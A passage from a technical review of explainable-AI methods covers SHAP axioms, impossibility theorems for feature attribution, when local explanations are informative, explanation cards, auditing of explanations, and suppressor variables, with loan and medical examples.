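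In the observational version of SHAP, learning either $x = 5$ or $y = 5$ identifies the rare case and raises the expected output to 25, so each feature gets half of the increase of 22.5. The model doesn't use $x$, but giving it credit is consistent with the dummy axiom for $v$, because learning $x$ changes the expected output. An auditor could wrongly conclude that the model uses a forbidden feature. The interventional version gives $x$ zero credit, but it may run the model on combinations of features that never occur.

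Kumar and colleagues describe another problem with the observational version, which is that the scores depend on how the data list the features. Suppose the data contain one applicant of each kind, and the bank's records list savings twice under different names. Before the duplication, the applicant with both a job and savings had SHAP values of 12.5 for the job and 17.5 for savings. With the duplicate column, the job gets 13.3 and each savings column gets 8.3. The job now ranks first, although every prediction is the same.

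Critics disagree about efficiency. In *Feature Importance*, the statisticians Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) see no reason importance should add up when features interact, and ask, "What does a Shapley value of 7.2 mean?" Il Idrissi and colleagues consider efficiency the essential axiom because it ties the scores to the quantity people want to explain. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) also defends it because it guarantees that the scores exactly reconstruct the prediction. But efficiency gives a clear meaning only to the sum. In the loan example, the SHAP values sum to 50, but so do the points from either order of adding the features.

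Verdinelli and Wasserman propose their own axioms. A feature's importance should be zero exactly when the expected outcome does not depend on it. It should not be affected by correlations with other features, and in a linear model it should equal the squared coefficient. Shapley values generally violate these axioms. Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend measuring the increase in prediction error from leaving a feature out, adjusted for how well the other features predict it. This measure does not satisfy all the axioms either, but measures that remove the effect of correlation completely are harder to estimate reliably. The axioms concern importance in the population, not in a particular model, so violating them is not an objection to using SHAP to describe a model. But the disagreement over axioms does show that deriving a measure from a set of axioms justifies it only to people who accept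 them.

SHAP values have a clear interpretation for some models. In a linear model with independent features, the value for feature $j$ is $\beta_j(x_j - E[X_j])$, the part of the prediction that comes from the feature's difference from its average. Kumar and colleagues consider a less clear case, a model that multiplies independent features whose averages are zero, and find that every feature gets an equal share of the output. If the features are 10 and 0.5, the output is 5 and each gets 2.5. But adding one unit to the smaller feature raises the output by 10, while adding one to the larger raises it by only 0.5. The equal split is defensible because resetting either feature to zero would make the output zero, but it would mislead someone looking for the most effective change.

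### Explanations as answers to people's questions

Another view starts from how people explain things to one another. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviewed research from philosophy and psychology and concluded that why-questions are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they leave the alternative unstated. They expect one or two causes, not a complete list, and statistical generalisations don't satisfy them without an underlying cause. People who give explanations also fit them to what they think the listener already believes. *Explainable AI* (2017) adds that a contrast can make explaining easier, because the explainer needs to understand only the difference between the two cases.

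SHAP values can be read as contrastive answers. Kumar and colleagues point out that when the baseline is a dataset, the values explain why the model gave this output rather than its average output. That may not be a contrast anyone has in mind. If a bank approves one applicant in four, the average decision is 0.25, which no applicant receives. A specific person makes a better baseline. If that person differs from the applicant in only one feature, the whole difference in score is due to that feature. If they differ in two features that interact, the SHAP formula still has to divide the joint effect by convention.

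*Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2021) argues that a good explanation depends on what its recipient knows and wants to do. A doctor may want an overview of a risk model when it is introduced, and later the reasons for one patient's score. Liao and collaborators interviewed 20 designers and collected more than 50 questions that users ask about AI systems, which they sorted into nine categories. Some categories cover why the system made a prediction, how to get a different one, and what would happen if an input changed. Others cover the system's performance and training data, which the algorithms described so far mostly do not address. Liao and Varshney recommend finding out what users ask before choosing a method.

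Bordt and colleagues agree that human questions should come first, but they consider the resemblance between human and algorithmic explanations superficial. They think it has encouraged researchers to expect algorithms to provide the broad understanding that people get from asking each other about their decisions. The two views differ in practice on the simplest question, "why?". Liao and Varshney suggest answering it with a feature-importance method, but Bordt and colleagues say such methods lack a clear interpretation. A designer who uses one still has to decide which alternative the user has in mind and choose a baseline to match. Interviews can reveal the alternative, but the designer can only tell from the method's definition whether its output answers the question.

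### Interpretability as a name for several goals

Doubts about the vocabulary predate this debate. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), Zachary Lipton argued that "interpretability" refers to several different things, which people want for different reasons. It can mean that a person can follow the whole model, that they can understand its individual parts, or only that they receive an explanation after the fact. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argued that the concept is poorly defined and that the problems that make people want it, such as bias, can often be tackled in other ways.

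*What do algorithms explain?* (Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues, 2024) argues that explainability is neither sufficient nor necessary for trust. An organisation may explain a model to justify its decisions, but the people affected may not find the justification convincing. They may also trust a model without any explanation, because of its past performance or its maker's reputation.

They also imagine Alice, whose spam filter has flagged an email, and list seven questions she might ask. In their view, explanation algorithms address only how the filter tells spam from other mail, by representing the filter as a simple function of attributes that people understand. They set aside why the filter flagged this email, because they think a full answer would include how developers chose and trained the model. This is a demanding reading of "why". If Alice wants to know why the email counted as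 spam rather than normal mail, a counterfactual that changes a few words answers her without that history.

Przemysław Biecek and Wojciech Samek, in *Explain to Question not to Justify* (2024), separate explanations that help developers and researchers question a model from those that justify its decisions to users and regulators, and argue that the first use deserves more attention. Questioning a model also requires less of an explanation. A developer can treat a feature's high score as a hint, remove the feature, retrain the model and see what happens, so the score may be useful even if it has no settled meaning. An applicant rejected by the model usually cannot run such a test and has to rely on what the explanation appears to mean.

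## What an explanation reveals about the model: the theorems

Counterfactual explanations have a clear meaning by the standard of Bordt and colleagues, but a single counterfactual gives the model's output at only one more input. Several groups have worked out mathematically what people can conclude from an explanation. For flexible models, they mostly found that explanations don't narrow down the model's behaviour, but they also identified conditions under which explanations do.

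### SHAP values as evidence about a model

Suppose a model has a single feature and returns it unchanged, so that $f(x) = x$, and the inputs range evenly from −1 to 1. With one feature, the SHAP value is the output minus the average output. At $x = 0$ both are zero, so the SHAP value is zero. A model that returns 0 for every input gets the same SHAP value, so nobody could tell from the SHAP value at $x = 0$ whether changing the input would change the output.

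Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. They treat an attribution as evidence for choosing between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near one case. Feature $j$ changes by at most $\delta$, and the other features stay fixed. One hypothesis might be that the output rises with feature $j$, and the other that it falls.

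The user applies some rule that uses the attribution to choose between the two hypotheses. The rule's specificity is its lowest probability of choosing the first hypothesis, over all models for which that hypothesis is true. Its sensitivity is its lowest probability of choosing the second hypothesis, over all models for which that one is true. If the user ignores the attribution, the two numbers always add up to 1. For example, tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always choosing the second hypothesis gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1.

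The theorem covers attributions with two properties. An attribution is complete if it satisfies the efficiency axiom, with the total measured from the average prediction over the baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - E[f(X)]$$

It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Interventional SHAP values and Integrated Gradients have both properties. For any such attribution and any rule for reading it, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

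$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The theorem has two conditions. The baseline must include some inputs outside the neighbourhood in question, and the class of possible models must be flexible enough to show the behaviour in question near the case and bend freely elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

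The proof keeps the model the same near the case and changes it further away. Suppose $f(x) = x$ holds only between −0.2 and 0.2, which covers a fifth of the inputs. If the outputs for the other four fifths average −1.25, the overall average is −1, and the SHAP value at $x = 0$ rises from 0 to 1. Changing the average for those four fifths can produce any other SHAP value. The same adjustment works for a model that falls near zero. So for every possible score, one model rises near the case and another falls, and a rule that depends only on the score must give the same answer for both.

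A positive score therefore doesn't prove that raising the feature would raise the output. The theorem also applies when people infer from a zero score that a feature is irrelevant. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from Shapley values close to zero that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival. The theorem covers features with a continuous range, whereas a trial either applies a criterion or drops it, but the inference can fail for such features too. For example, a loan model might add 10 points for a job if the applicant has no savings and subtract 10 points if the applicant has them. If the baseline is (0,0), an applicant with both a job and savings gets a SHAP value of zero for the job because the two effects cancel.

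The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient, because the gradient isn't complete and doesn't depend on a baseline. At $x = 0$ it is 1 for $f(x) = x$ and 0 for the constant model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always correctly shows whether a model reacts to a small enough change in a feature, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients may do no better than guessing. The theorem is about what users lose when a method satisfies completeness and linearity, as SHAP does. Sarpong and Commey instead describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is a different claim.

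### Simple models and trained networks

The theorem concerns the worst case, so a rule that fails on even one model in the class counts as failing. Rules might work better on the models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance, beginning with simple formulas of the form $ax^n - x$. With $a = 1$, $n = 2$ and inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1, the output at $x = 1$ is 0 and the average output is 1/3. The SHAP value there is therefore −1/3, but the slope is 1. They prove that if $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, then for certain baselines the sign of a complete and linear attribution at $x = 1$ disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

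They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. They checked whether attributions could predict which direction raised the output and whether the feature had an unusually large effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. The gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images no method clearly beat guessing.

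The test of direction put SHAP at a disadvantage by treating a high score as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. That reading fails even for a linear model. If a bank's score is twice an applicant's income in thousands of pounds, an applicant with a below-average income gets a negative SHAP value, even though a higher income would raise the score. When incomes are symmetric around the average, the sign is right only half the time. Someone who knows both the applicant's income and the average can correct for this. Integrated Gradients avoids the problem in linear models if the baseline is each feature's minimum, and in the experiments this baseline generally did better than one at the average. The direction test is therefore mostly evidence against one common way of reading SHAP values, whereas the theorem applies to every way of reading them.

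### Asking the model directly

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to define the question precisely and then run the model on the relevant inputs. To find out whether the output reacts to a feature, for example, a user can try $n$ random values of it within the range of interest. If the output can't change faster than some rate $L$, they prove that a simple test of this kind never raises a false alarm and detects a change of size $\varepsilon$ within a range of width $\delta$ with probability

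$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

Suppose $L$ is 1 and the user wants to know whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by 1%. Each trial then has a 40% chance of detecting the effect, and five trials together have a 92% chance.

The number of model runs needed rises steeply when several features change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that it takes roughly 20,000 runs to detect an effect with more than 90% probability. At the same rate, 20 features would take about 200 million. Many practical questions are much narrower. For example, a bank needs to run its model only once to find out whether an income of £45,000 would have been enough for a loan.

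LIME and KernelSHAP also run the model on many altered inputs, but they use the results to estimate a summary. *The Query Channel* (2026) shows that if the number of altered inputs is too small for the amount of detail in the explanation, these methods can't recover it reliably, even when a simple and correct explanation exists. For a user with one specific question, running the model on the relevant input avoids this source of error too.

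### What an explanation rules out

Bilodeau and colleagues fix a question about the model and ask whether an attribution can answer it. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, revised in November 2026, asks whether an explanation narrows down the model's behaviour in any way at all. It starts from what the recipient already knows, represented by a class $\mathcal{F}$ of models that the true model $f$ might be. After seeing the prediction for a case $x_0$, the recipient can rule out every model with a different prediction there. An explanation $\mathcal{E}(f, x_0)$ may rule out more:

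$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g, x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f, x_0)\}$$

In the loan example, suppose an applicant with a job and savings knows only that the bank uses a table of four scores. The applicant's score of 50 doesn't determine the other three. The bank then reports SHAP values of 20 for the job and 30 for the savings, with (0,0) as the baseline. Since the values add up to 50, an applicant with neither feature must score 0. The values also differ by 10, so savings alone must score 10 points more than a job alone. The applicant still can't tell whether a job alone scores 10 and savings alone 20, or 15 and 25, but the explanation has ruled out most of the possible tables.

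Ruling out a few models is not enough to make an explanation useful. The output of a decision tree is constant between its cuts, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. When a recipient learns that the gradient at a case is zero, this rules out only the trees with a cut running exactly through that case. The paper therefore calls an explanation informative only if it restricts the outputs that the model could produce on a random sample of inputs:

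$$\Pr_{S}\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr) > 0$$

Here $S$ is a sample of $n$ inputs, and $\mathcal{F}|_S$ is the set of all combinations of outputs that models in $\mathcal{F}$ can produce on $S$. For practically any finite set of other inputs, an uninformative explanation rules out none of the combinations of outputs that were possible before it.

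This requirement differs from faithfulness, which is agreement between an explanation and the model. An algorithm that returned the prediction as the explanation would be perfectly faithful, but the recipient would learn nothing new.

### Results for four kinds of explanation

The function $x + 0.001\sin(10000x)$ shows how a correct gradient can mislead. Its values never differ from $x$ by more than 0.001, so its graph looks like a straight line with a slope of 1. But at $x = 0$ its slope is $1 + 0.001 \times 10000 = 11$. A user who relied on the gradient would expect an increase of 0.1 in the input to raise the output by 1.1, but the output rises by only about 0.1. The prediction and gradient at a single point fully determine a model that is exactly linear, but if the model could have tiny ripples, the gradient gives no information about the effect of a change this large.

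The general proof works in a similar way. For any finite sample of other inputs, there is a small region around $x_0$ that contains none of them. We can change a differentiable function inside that region to give it any gradient at $x_0$ without changing its values on the sample. Limiting how fast the gradient can change prevents this, because the gradient at $x_0$ then constrains the function's values nearby. Limiting only how steep the function can be doesn't prevent it, because the gradient can still change very quickly.

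SHAP values depend on more of the model than gradients do, but a similar result holds. With interventional SHAP, the values for $x_0$ depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with $x_0$. If all features are continuous, a random sample almost never contains such an input. A decision tree of unlimited depth can put a tiny box around each sampled input, give it any output, and offset the change in the average elsewhere, without changing the SHAP values. This works even for sums of one-feature trees, although SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly in such models. But a tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, and once the sampled inputs reach all of them, the tree can no longer be adjusted to fit the SHAP values.

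The paper also proves that when two features are always equal, interventional SHAP values reveal nothing about the model's outputs for realistic inputs, because they partly depend on feature combinations that never occur. This holds even for a simple class of models that are constant within each cell of a fixed grid and have an average output of zero.

Anchors are uninformative for trees of unlimited depth unless their precision is 100%. A rule with 95% precision allows exceptions, which could lie at any finite set of inputs other than $x_0$. With 100% precision, the recipient knows the label throughout a region, but such a guarantee may not be available. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) studies structured data such as molecules, and looks for a part of the input that guarantees the prediction whatever surrounds it. Some cases make it impossible to find such a guarantee for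 every input. In one standard dataset of enzymes, only 2.2% of cases do this, but removing the obstacle would require changing the labels of 82% of all cases.

How much a counterfactual explanation reveals depends on whether the counterfactual is guaranteed to be the nearest input with a different label. If it is, all inputs closer to $x_0$ have the same label as $x_0$, so the explanation is informative even for very flexible models. Practical search algorithms usually find a close counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the nearest. Such a counterfactual establishes the label of only one more input, and the model could do anything around it. The smallest single-feature change that alters the label has the same limitation, because it doesn't show what happens when several features change together.

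A counterfactual without this guarantee becomes informative if there is a limit on how fast the model's score can change and the recipient learns the counterfactual's score. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that an income of £45,000 would have put their score 5 points above the approval threshold, and that the score never changes by more than 1 point per £1,000 of income. If nothing else about the applicant changes, any income between £40,000 and £50,000 leads to approval.

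| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Becomes informative with |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even with a limit on its slope; any polynomial | limits on the slope and on how fast it changes; limits on a polynomial's degree and coefficients |
| SHAP values (interventional) | any decision tree; any sum of one-feature trees | a limit on the depth of a decision tree |
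| Anchor | any decision tree, if precision is below 100% | a limit on depth, or exactly 100% precision |
| Counterfactual | any decision tree, continuous function or differentiable function | a limit on depth; a limit on how fast the score changes, plus the counterfactual's score; a guarantee that it is the nearest |

If one explanation is uninformative for a class in the table, any finite number of the same kind is also uninformative. The exception is overlapping anchors, since two imperfect rules can together guarantee the label in some region.

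### How much the results matter in practice

The class $\mathcal{F}$ represents what the recipient knows about the model, which may be much less than what is true of it. Even if a bank uses a shallow decision tree, its explanations are uninformative in this sense to an applicant who doesn't know the tree is shallow. The results hold even if the bank is honest, and clearer presentation can't solve the problem because the explanations don't contain the missing information.

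However, the standard counts only what a recipient can rule out with certainty. If 20 randomly chosen new applicants satisfy an anchor with 95% precision, the model will on average give 19 of them the predicted label. Most people would find this informative, but the definition ignores it because any particular 20 applicants might be exceptions. SHAP values reveal the model's average output, which equals the prediction minus the sum of the scores. The definition ignores this too, because an average over the whole population doesn't determine the outputs for any finite group. The paper leaves high-probability conclusions to future research.

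The positive results can also sound stronger than they are. SHAP values are informative for decision trees under any limit on depth, even 1,000. Every trained tree has finite depth, so the result formally applies to any recipient who knows a limit on it. But with a limit of only 20, the tree could have more than a million final branches, and the proof relies on a sample large enough to use them all. The theorems establish only whether an explanation contains any information, not how much it contains or whether a person could use it.

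The theorems are also limited to tabular data, and the results for SHAP assume continuous features. In the loan model with two yes/no features, other applicants often share a feature value with the person concerned, and the SHAP values do rule out many tables. Real data usually include both types of feature. How much SHAP values reveal about a particular trained model therefore has to be tested by experiment. Bilodeau and colleagues did this for small networks and questions about single features, and the results were discouraging.

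*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* accepts that an explanation can be a useful hint in exploratory data analysis or when looking for errors in code, even if it is sometimes wrong. A developer can test the hint by retraining the model, so a false lead only wastes some time. In a legal or safety-critical setting, the recipient usually wants to draw a reliable conclusion about other inputs, which an uninformative explanation can't support. For example, a doctor may want to know how a patient's predicted risk would change if the highlighted blood pressure came down.

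*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a formally verified proof of another limit: when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete across several equally good models. If a bank's records list savings twice, one model may rely on the first column and a retrained model on the second. A ranking faithful to each model must then change after retraining, though nothing about the applicants has changed.

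### Explanations with guarantees

An explanation can become informative when the recipient knows more about the model, so one response is to supply that knowledge with the explanation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea. It comes from largely the same group that proved the theorems about informativeness.

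In one example, a 32-year-old woman with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account is refused a loan. She learns from a counterfactual explanation that a balance of $14,000 would have been enough, so she plans to earn a little more and save $5,000 a year for two years. Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, and that being 34 and having a higher income won't matter. She may also assume that people with similar finances would get the same advice. A counterfactual explanation doesn't guarantee any of this.

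An explanation card states which of these assumptions hold. Günther and colleagues produced one for a decision tree trained on German credit data. The card's advice to a refused applicant is to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this advice remains valid for any larger amount as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other credits make no difference, but a change of job or in the number of dependants could alter the decision. The card also states that similar applicants who are under 26.5, have no checking account and have saved less than 100 Deutschmarks get the same refusal and the same advice.

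The provider finds lower and upper limits for each feature such that the model approves everyone within them. The counterfactual is then informative because it comes with a region where every label is known, as an anchor with 100% precision does. For SHAP, a card shows how stable the values are around the case and whether strong interactions between features prevent a simple reading. If a model is so irregular that the stable region is tiny, the recipient can see this on the card and knows not to rely on the explanation.

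Cards are more promising than another attribution formula because they supply the information the theorems show to be missing. But they depend on the provider to calculate the guarantees and report them truthfully. An applicant who receives a card can't check whether everyone in the region would be approved.

### Checking explanations from the outside

A company that screens job applications has a motive to make its explanations look fair, and it controls both the model and the explanation algorithm. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask whether outsiders could detect false explanations by pooling the ones they receive. The auditor, who might be a regulator or a group of applicants, sees the decision and explanation for each case in a random sample but can't run the model.

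They represent a local explanation as a pair $(R_x, g_x)$, where $R_x$ is a region around the case $x$ and $g_x$ is a simple model that is supposed to imitate the real one within it. For an anchor, the region is the set of cases that obey the rule, and the simple model assigns them all the same label. For LIME and gradients, the simple model is linear. The auditor first chooses an acceptable error rate $\gamma$. The aim is then to estimate the explainability loss, which is the share of cases whose explanation is wrong for at least a fraction $\gamma$ of its region:

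$$L_\gamma = \Pr_x\Bigl[\Pr_{x'}\bigl(g_x(x') \ne f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\bigr) \ge \gamma\Bigr]$$

To check an explanation this way, the auditor needs other cases from the same region. If a rule covers 10% of applicants, a sample of 1,000 contains about 100 people to test it on, but if it covers one in a million, the sample will almost certainly contain nobody else. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the share of the population in the smallest region. With fewer cases, any auditing method will be wrong at least a third of the time for some combination of model and explanations. They also give a method that succeeds with about this many cases.

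The regions can be extremely small when there are many features. In one of Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's examples, the data lie on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, and the model labels the middle sphere differently from the other two. A linear explanation for a case on the outer sphere either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data. With 21 features, that is about one case in 3.5 billion. They expect the same problem with real image data, since highlighting the pixels of one photograph gives very little information about any other. They think anchors are practical to audit for tabular data with few features.

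The framework doesn't cover SHAP values, because it isn't clear which region or simple model they correspond to. An outsider who receives only SHAP values therefore can't do this kind of check. Passing the check also doesn't prove honesty, because explanations can match the model locally and still mislead people in other ways.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that in complex settings with many features, an auditor needs access to the model itself. An auditor who can run the model can check the guarantees on an explanation card and use the direct tests that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Explanations may still reduce the number of queries such an audit needs. *XAudit* (2022) studies auditors who choose their own queries and receive an explanation with each answer. In the worst case, some types of explanation save few queries or none, but in the paper's experiments every type tested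 significantly reduced the average number of queries. But the analysis assumes the explanations are correct, so an auditor who suspects the provider would still have to check them against the model.

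## What explanations reveal about the data and the world: proofs and simulated data

An auditor who can run a bank's model can find out how it treats any applicant, but not whether savings make people more likely to repay. Exploratory analysis, scientific discovery and advice on what to change all involve questions like this one about the world. For these purposes, an explanation can describe the model correctly and still lead people to a false conclusion.

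### A useful feature that is unrelated to the target

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, show how this happens with an example that has only two features. The target $Y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are

$$X_1 = Y + H_1, \qquad X_2 = H_2$$

where $H_1$ and $H_2$ are random noise, independent of $Y$ but correlated with each other. Suppose that both have a variance of 1 and that their correlation is 0.8. $X_2$ contains nothing but noise, so anyone who predicts $Y$ from it alone will be right half the time.

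$X_2$ is still useful, because its noise resembles the noise in $X_1$. Subtracting $0.8X_2$ from $X_1$ reduces the noise's variance from 1 to 0.36. The best linear model does this. Its weights, scaled so that their squares add up to 1, are 0.78 for $X_1$ and −0.62 for $X_2$. The model is right 95% of the time, compared with 84% for a model that uses only $X_1$.

Statisticians call a feature like $X_2$ a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the target but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature. In a medical example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model adjusts for age before judging whether a patient's pressure is unusual. A doctor who sees that age is important to the model could easily conclude that the disease depends on age.

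Looking only at the highest-ranked features doesn't avoid the mistake. If the noise in $X_1$ is three times as large as the noise in $X_2$, the best model gives $X_2$ a weight 2.4 times that of $X_1$.

### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues argue that people who use explanations to learn about the world assume that an important feature is related to the target. They call this the statistical association property. An attribution method has the property if

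$$e_j \neq 0 \ \Rightarrow\ X_j \not\perp Y$$

where $e_j$ is the score of feature $j$ and the right-hand side means that the feature and the target are statistically dependent. In practice, a score counts as non-zero only if it differs significantly from zero. The condition works in one direction only, so a method may give zero to a feature that is related to the target, for example because the model doesn't use it.

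*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) works out what common methods return for the two-feature example. The table gives the results when both features equal 1, with the same variances and correlation as before.

| Method | Result for $X_1$ | Result for $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight or gradient | 0.78 | −0.62 |
| Permutation importance (rise in squared error) | 2.34 | 0.78 |
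| SHAP, interventional version | 0.78 | −0.62 |
| SHAP, observational version | 0.41 | −0.25 |
| Nearest counterfactual (straight-line distance) | lower by 0.12 | raise by 0.10 |

All of these methods involve $X_2$, so none has the property. The same is true of LIME, Integrated Gradients, partial dependence plots and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a neural network's output backwards through its layers and divides it among the inputs. A common test of explanations also lacks the property. It deletes the features that an explanation ranks highly and checks whether the model gets worse. Deleting $X_2$ makes the model worse, so an explanation that highlights $X_2$ would pass.

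The result for counterfactuals depends on the distance measure. With the measure Wachter and colleagues use, the nearest counterfactual in this example would change only $X_1$.

A few methods do give $X_2$ zero. One averages the model's output over all cases with a particular value of $X_2$. The average is the same for every value of $X_2$ because cases with a high $X_2$ also tend to have a high $X_1$, and the two effects cancel. A partial dependence plot doesn't show this cancellation because it changes $X_2$ while leaving $X_1$ as it was.

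### Tests on simulated images

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) tested the methods on more complicated data in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. They simulated 8 by 8 pixel images, each belonging to one of two classes, so they knew which pixels carried information. The class affected patches in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor, unrelated to the class, affected patches in the upper left and upper right corners, and correlated noise covered the whole image. An explanation that highlights the right half is therefore wrong about where the information is.

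They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each dataset. They then measured how well each method separated informative pixels from the rest, using the probability that a randomly chosen informative pixel gets a higher score than a randomly chosen uninformative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

When the signal was strongest, the classifiers were almost always right, but LIME and permutation importance scored only about 0.6. SHAP and LRP did moderately well, and the best methods, which account for correlations in the training data, came close to 1. Permutation importance and LRP rated the upper right corner, which contained no information about the class, as more important than the lower left corner, which contained the signal without the distractor.

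These images were designed to contain strong suppressors, so the results don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. Wilming and colleagues say its frequency is hard to estimate and probably varies between fields. They recommend that researchers run simulations that resemble their own data before relying on a method.

Photographs raise another problem, because explanations may highlight whatever stands out visually. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using 4,800 pictures of each. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one version of the data, on half of each in a second, and on none in a third. The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Their probability of ranking a random dog above a random cat fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark became equally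 common on both animals.

Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to test pictures with and without the watermark. All five highlighted the watermark whenever it was present, even for networks trained without it. Its presence in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods assigned to that area, but whether it had been informative in training explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network.

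Some of this credit may accurately describe the networks. Those trained without watermarks scored slightly lower on test data where half the pictures had one (0.87 instead of 0.90), so the watermark did affect their output. But someone who saw only the maps could not have told which networks had learned to associate the watermark with dogs.

### Whether the scores are wrong

Defenders of these methods can reply that the scores correctly describe the model. If $X_2$ rises by 1 and $X_1$ stays the same, the output falls by 0.62. Knowing this is useful to a developer, who might otherwise remove $X_2$ because it has nothing to do with the target and see accuracy drop from 95% to 84%. On this view, users make the mistake when they treat a fact about the model as a fact about the disease.

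Wilming and colleagues accept that a feature's influence on the output can be worth knowing when debugging a model, but argue that it gives limited insight into how the model behaves on real cases, where the features don't change independently. For example, when $X_2$ is higher by 1, $X_1$ is on average higher by 0.8, and the expected change in the output is 0.78 × 0.8 − 0.62, which is zero up to rounding.

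Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model may use sex as evidence of ability, or to correct another feature that differs between men and women for reasons unrelated to ability. The weight on sex alone doesn't show which. An auditor checking for discrimination can learn more by directly comparing the model's decisions and errors for men and women.

The reply is right about the scores, but it also means they can't be used on their own for scientific discovery. The statistical association property has a limit too, because some features are informative only in combination. Suppose two genes are each active in half of all patients, independently of each other, and a disease occurs exactly when only one of them is active. Half of the patients with an active first gene have the disease, and so do half of the others. Each gene alone is unrelated to the disease, but together they predict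 it perfectly. A method with the property would have to give both genes a score of zero. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, acknowledge that, for this reason, scoring one feature at a time is not enough. The property can therefore test whether a feature is related to the target on its own, but it is not a suitable test for every claim about the world.

### Two versions of SHAP when one feature copies another

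The two versions of SHAP in the table are also known as marginal SHAP, which is the interventional version, and conditional SHAP, which is the observational one. A model that returns its first feature and ignores the second makes the difference clear:

$$f(x) = x_1, \qquad x_2 = x_1 \text{ in all the data}$$

Suppose both features average 0 and equal 2 in the case being explained. Marginal SHAP ignores the link between the features, so learning $x_2$ doesn't change the expected output, and the scores are 2 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. With conditional SHAP, learning that $x_2$ is 2 also reveals that $x_1$ is 2, so whichever feature comes first in the order gets 2 and the other gets 0. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a score of 1.

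If retraining the model gives $f(x) = x_2$ instead, the marginal scores switch to 0 and 2. The conditional scores are still 1 and 1, because they depend only on the model's outputs for cases that occur in the data.

The example shows why Chen and colleagues got better results with marginal SHAP for questions about the formula, and with conditional SHAP for finding features that carry information. If a bank has promised not to use postcodes, a non-zero marginal score for postcode shows that its formula uses them.

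But both marginal and conditional SHAP explain the model's output, not the target. Conditional SHAP gives credit to the suppressor in Haufe's example, even though it accounts for the correlation between the features. A scientist who switches from marginal to conditional SHAP avoids missing duplicated features, but still can't assume that every feature with a high score is related to the disease.

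### Why readable models have the same problem

The model in Haufe's example is only a weighted sum of two numbers. The weight of −0.62 is part of the model, so replacing a post-hoc explanation with an interpretable model doesn't solve the problem. Haufe and colleagues note that models with few features can also include suppressors. The curves of a generalized additive model can slope up or down for a feature unrelated to the target. A reader can see how such models combine their inputs, but not why that combination predicts well.

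The best-known case of this kind comes from a 1990s project that aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model was a list of readable rules, and according to one rule, patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Using the rule to decide whom to treat at home could have killed patients with asthma by denying them that care.

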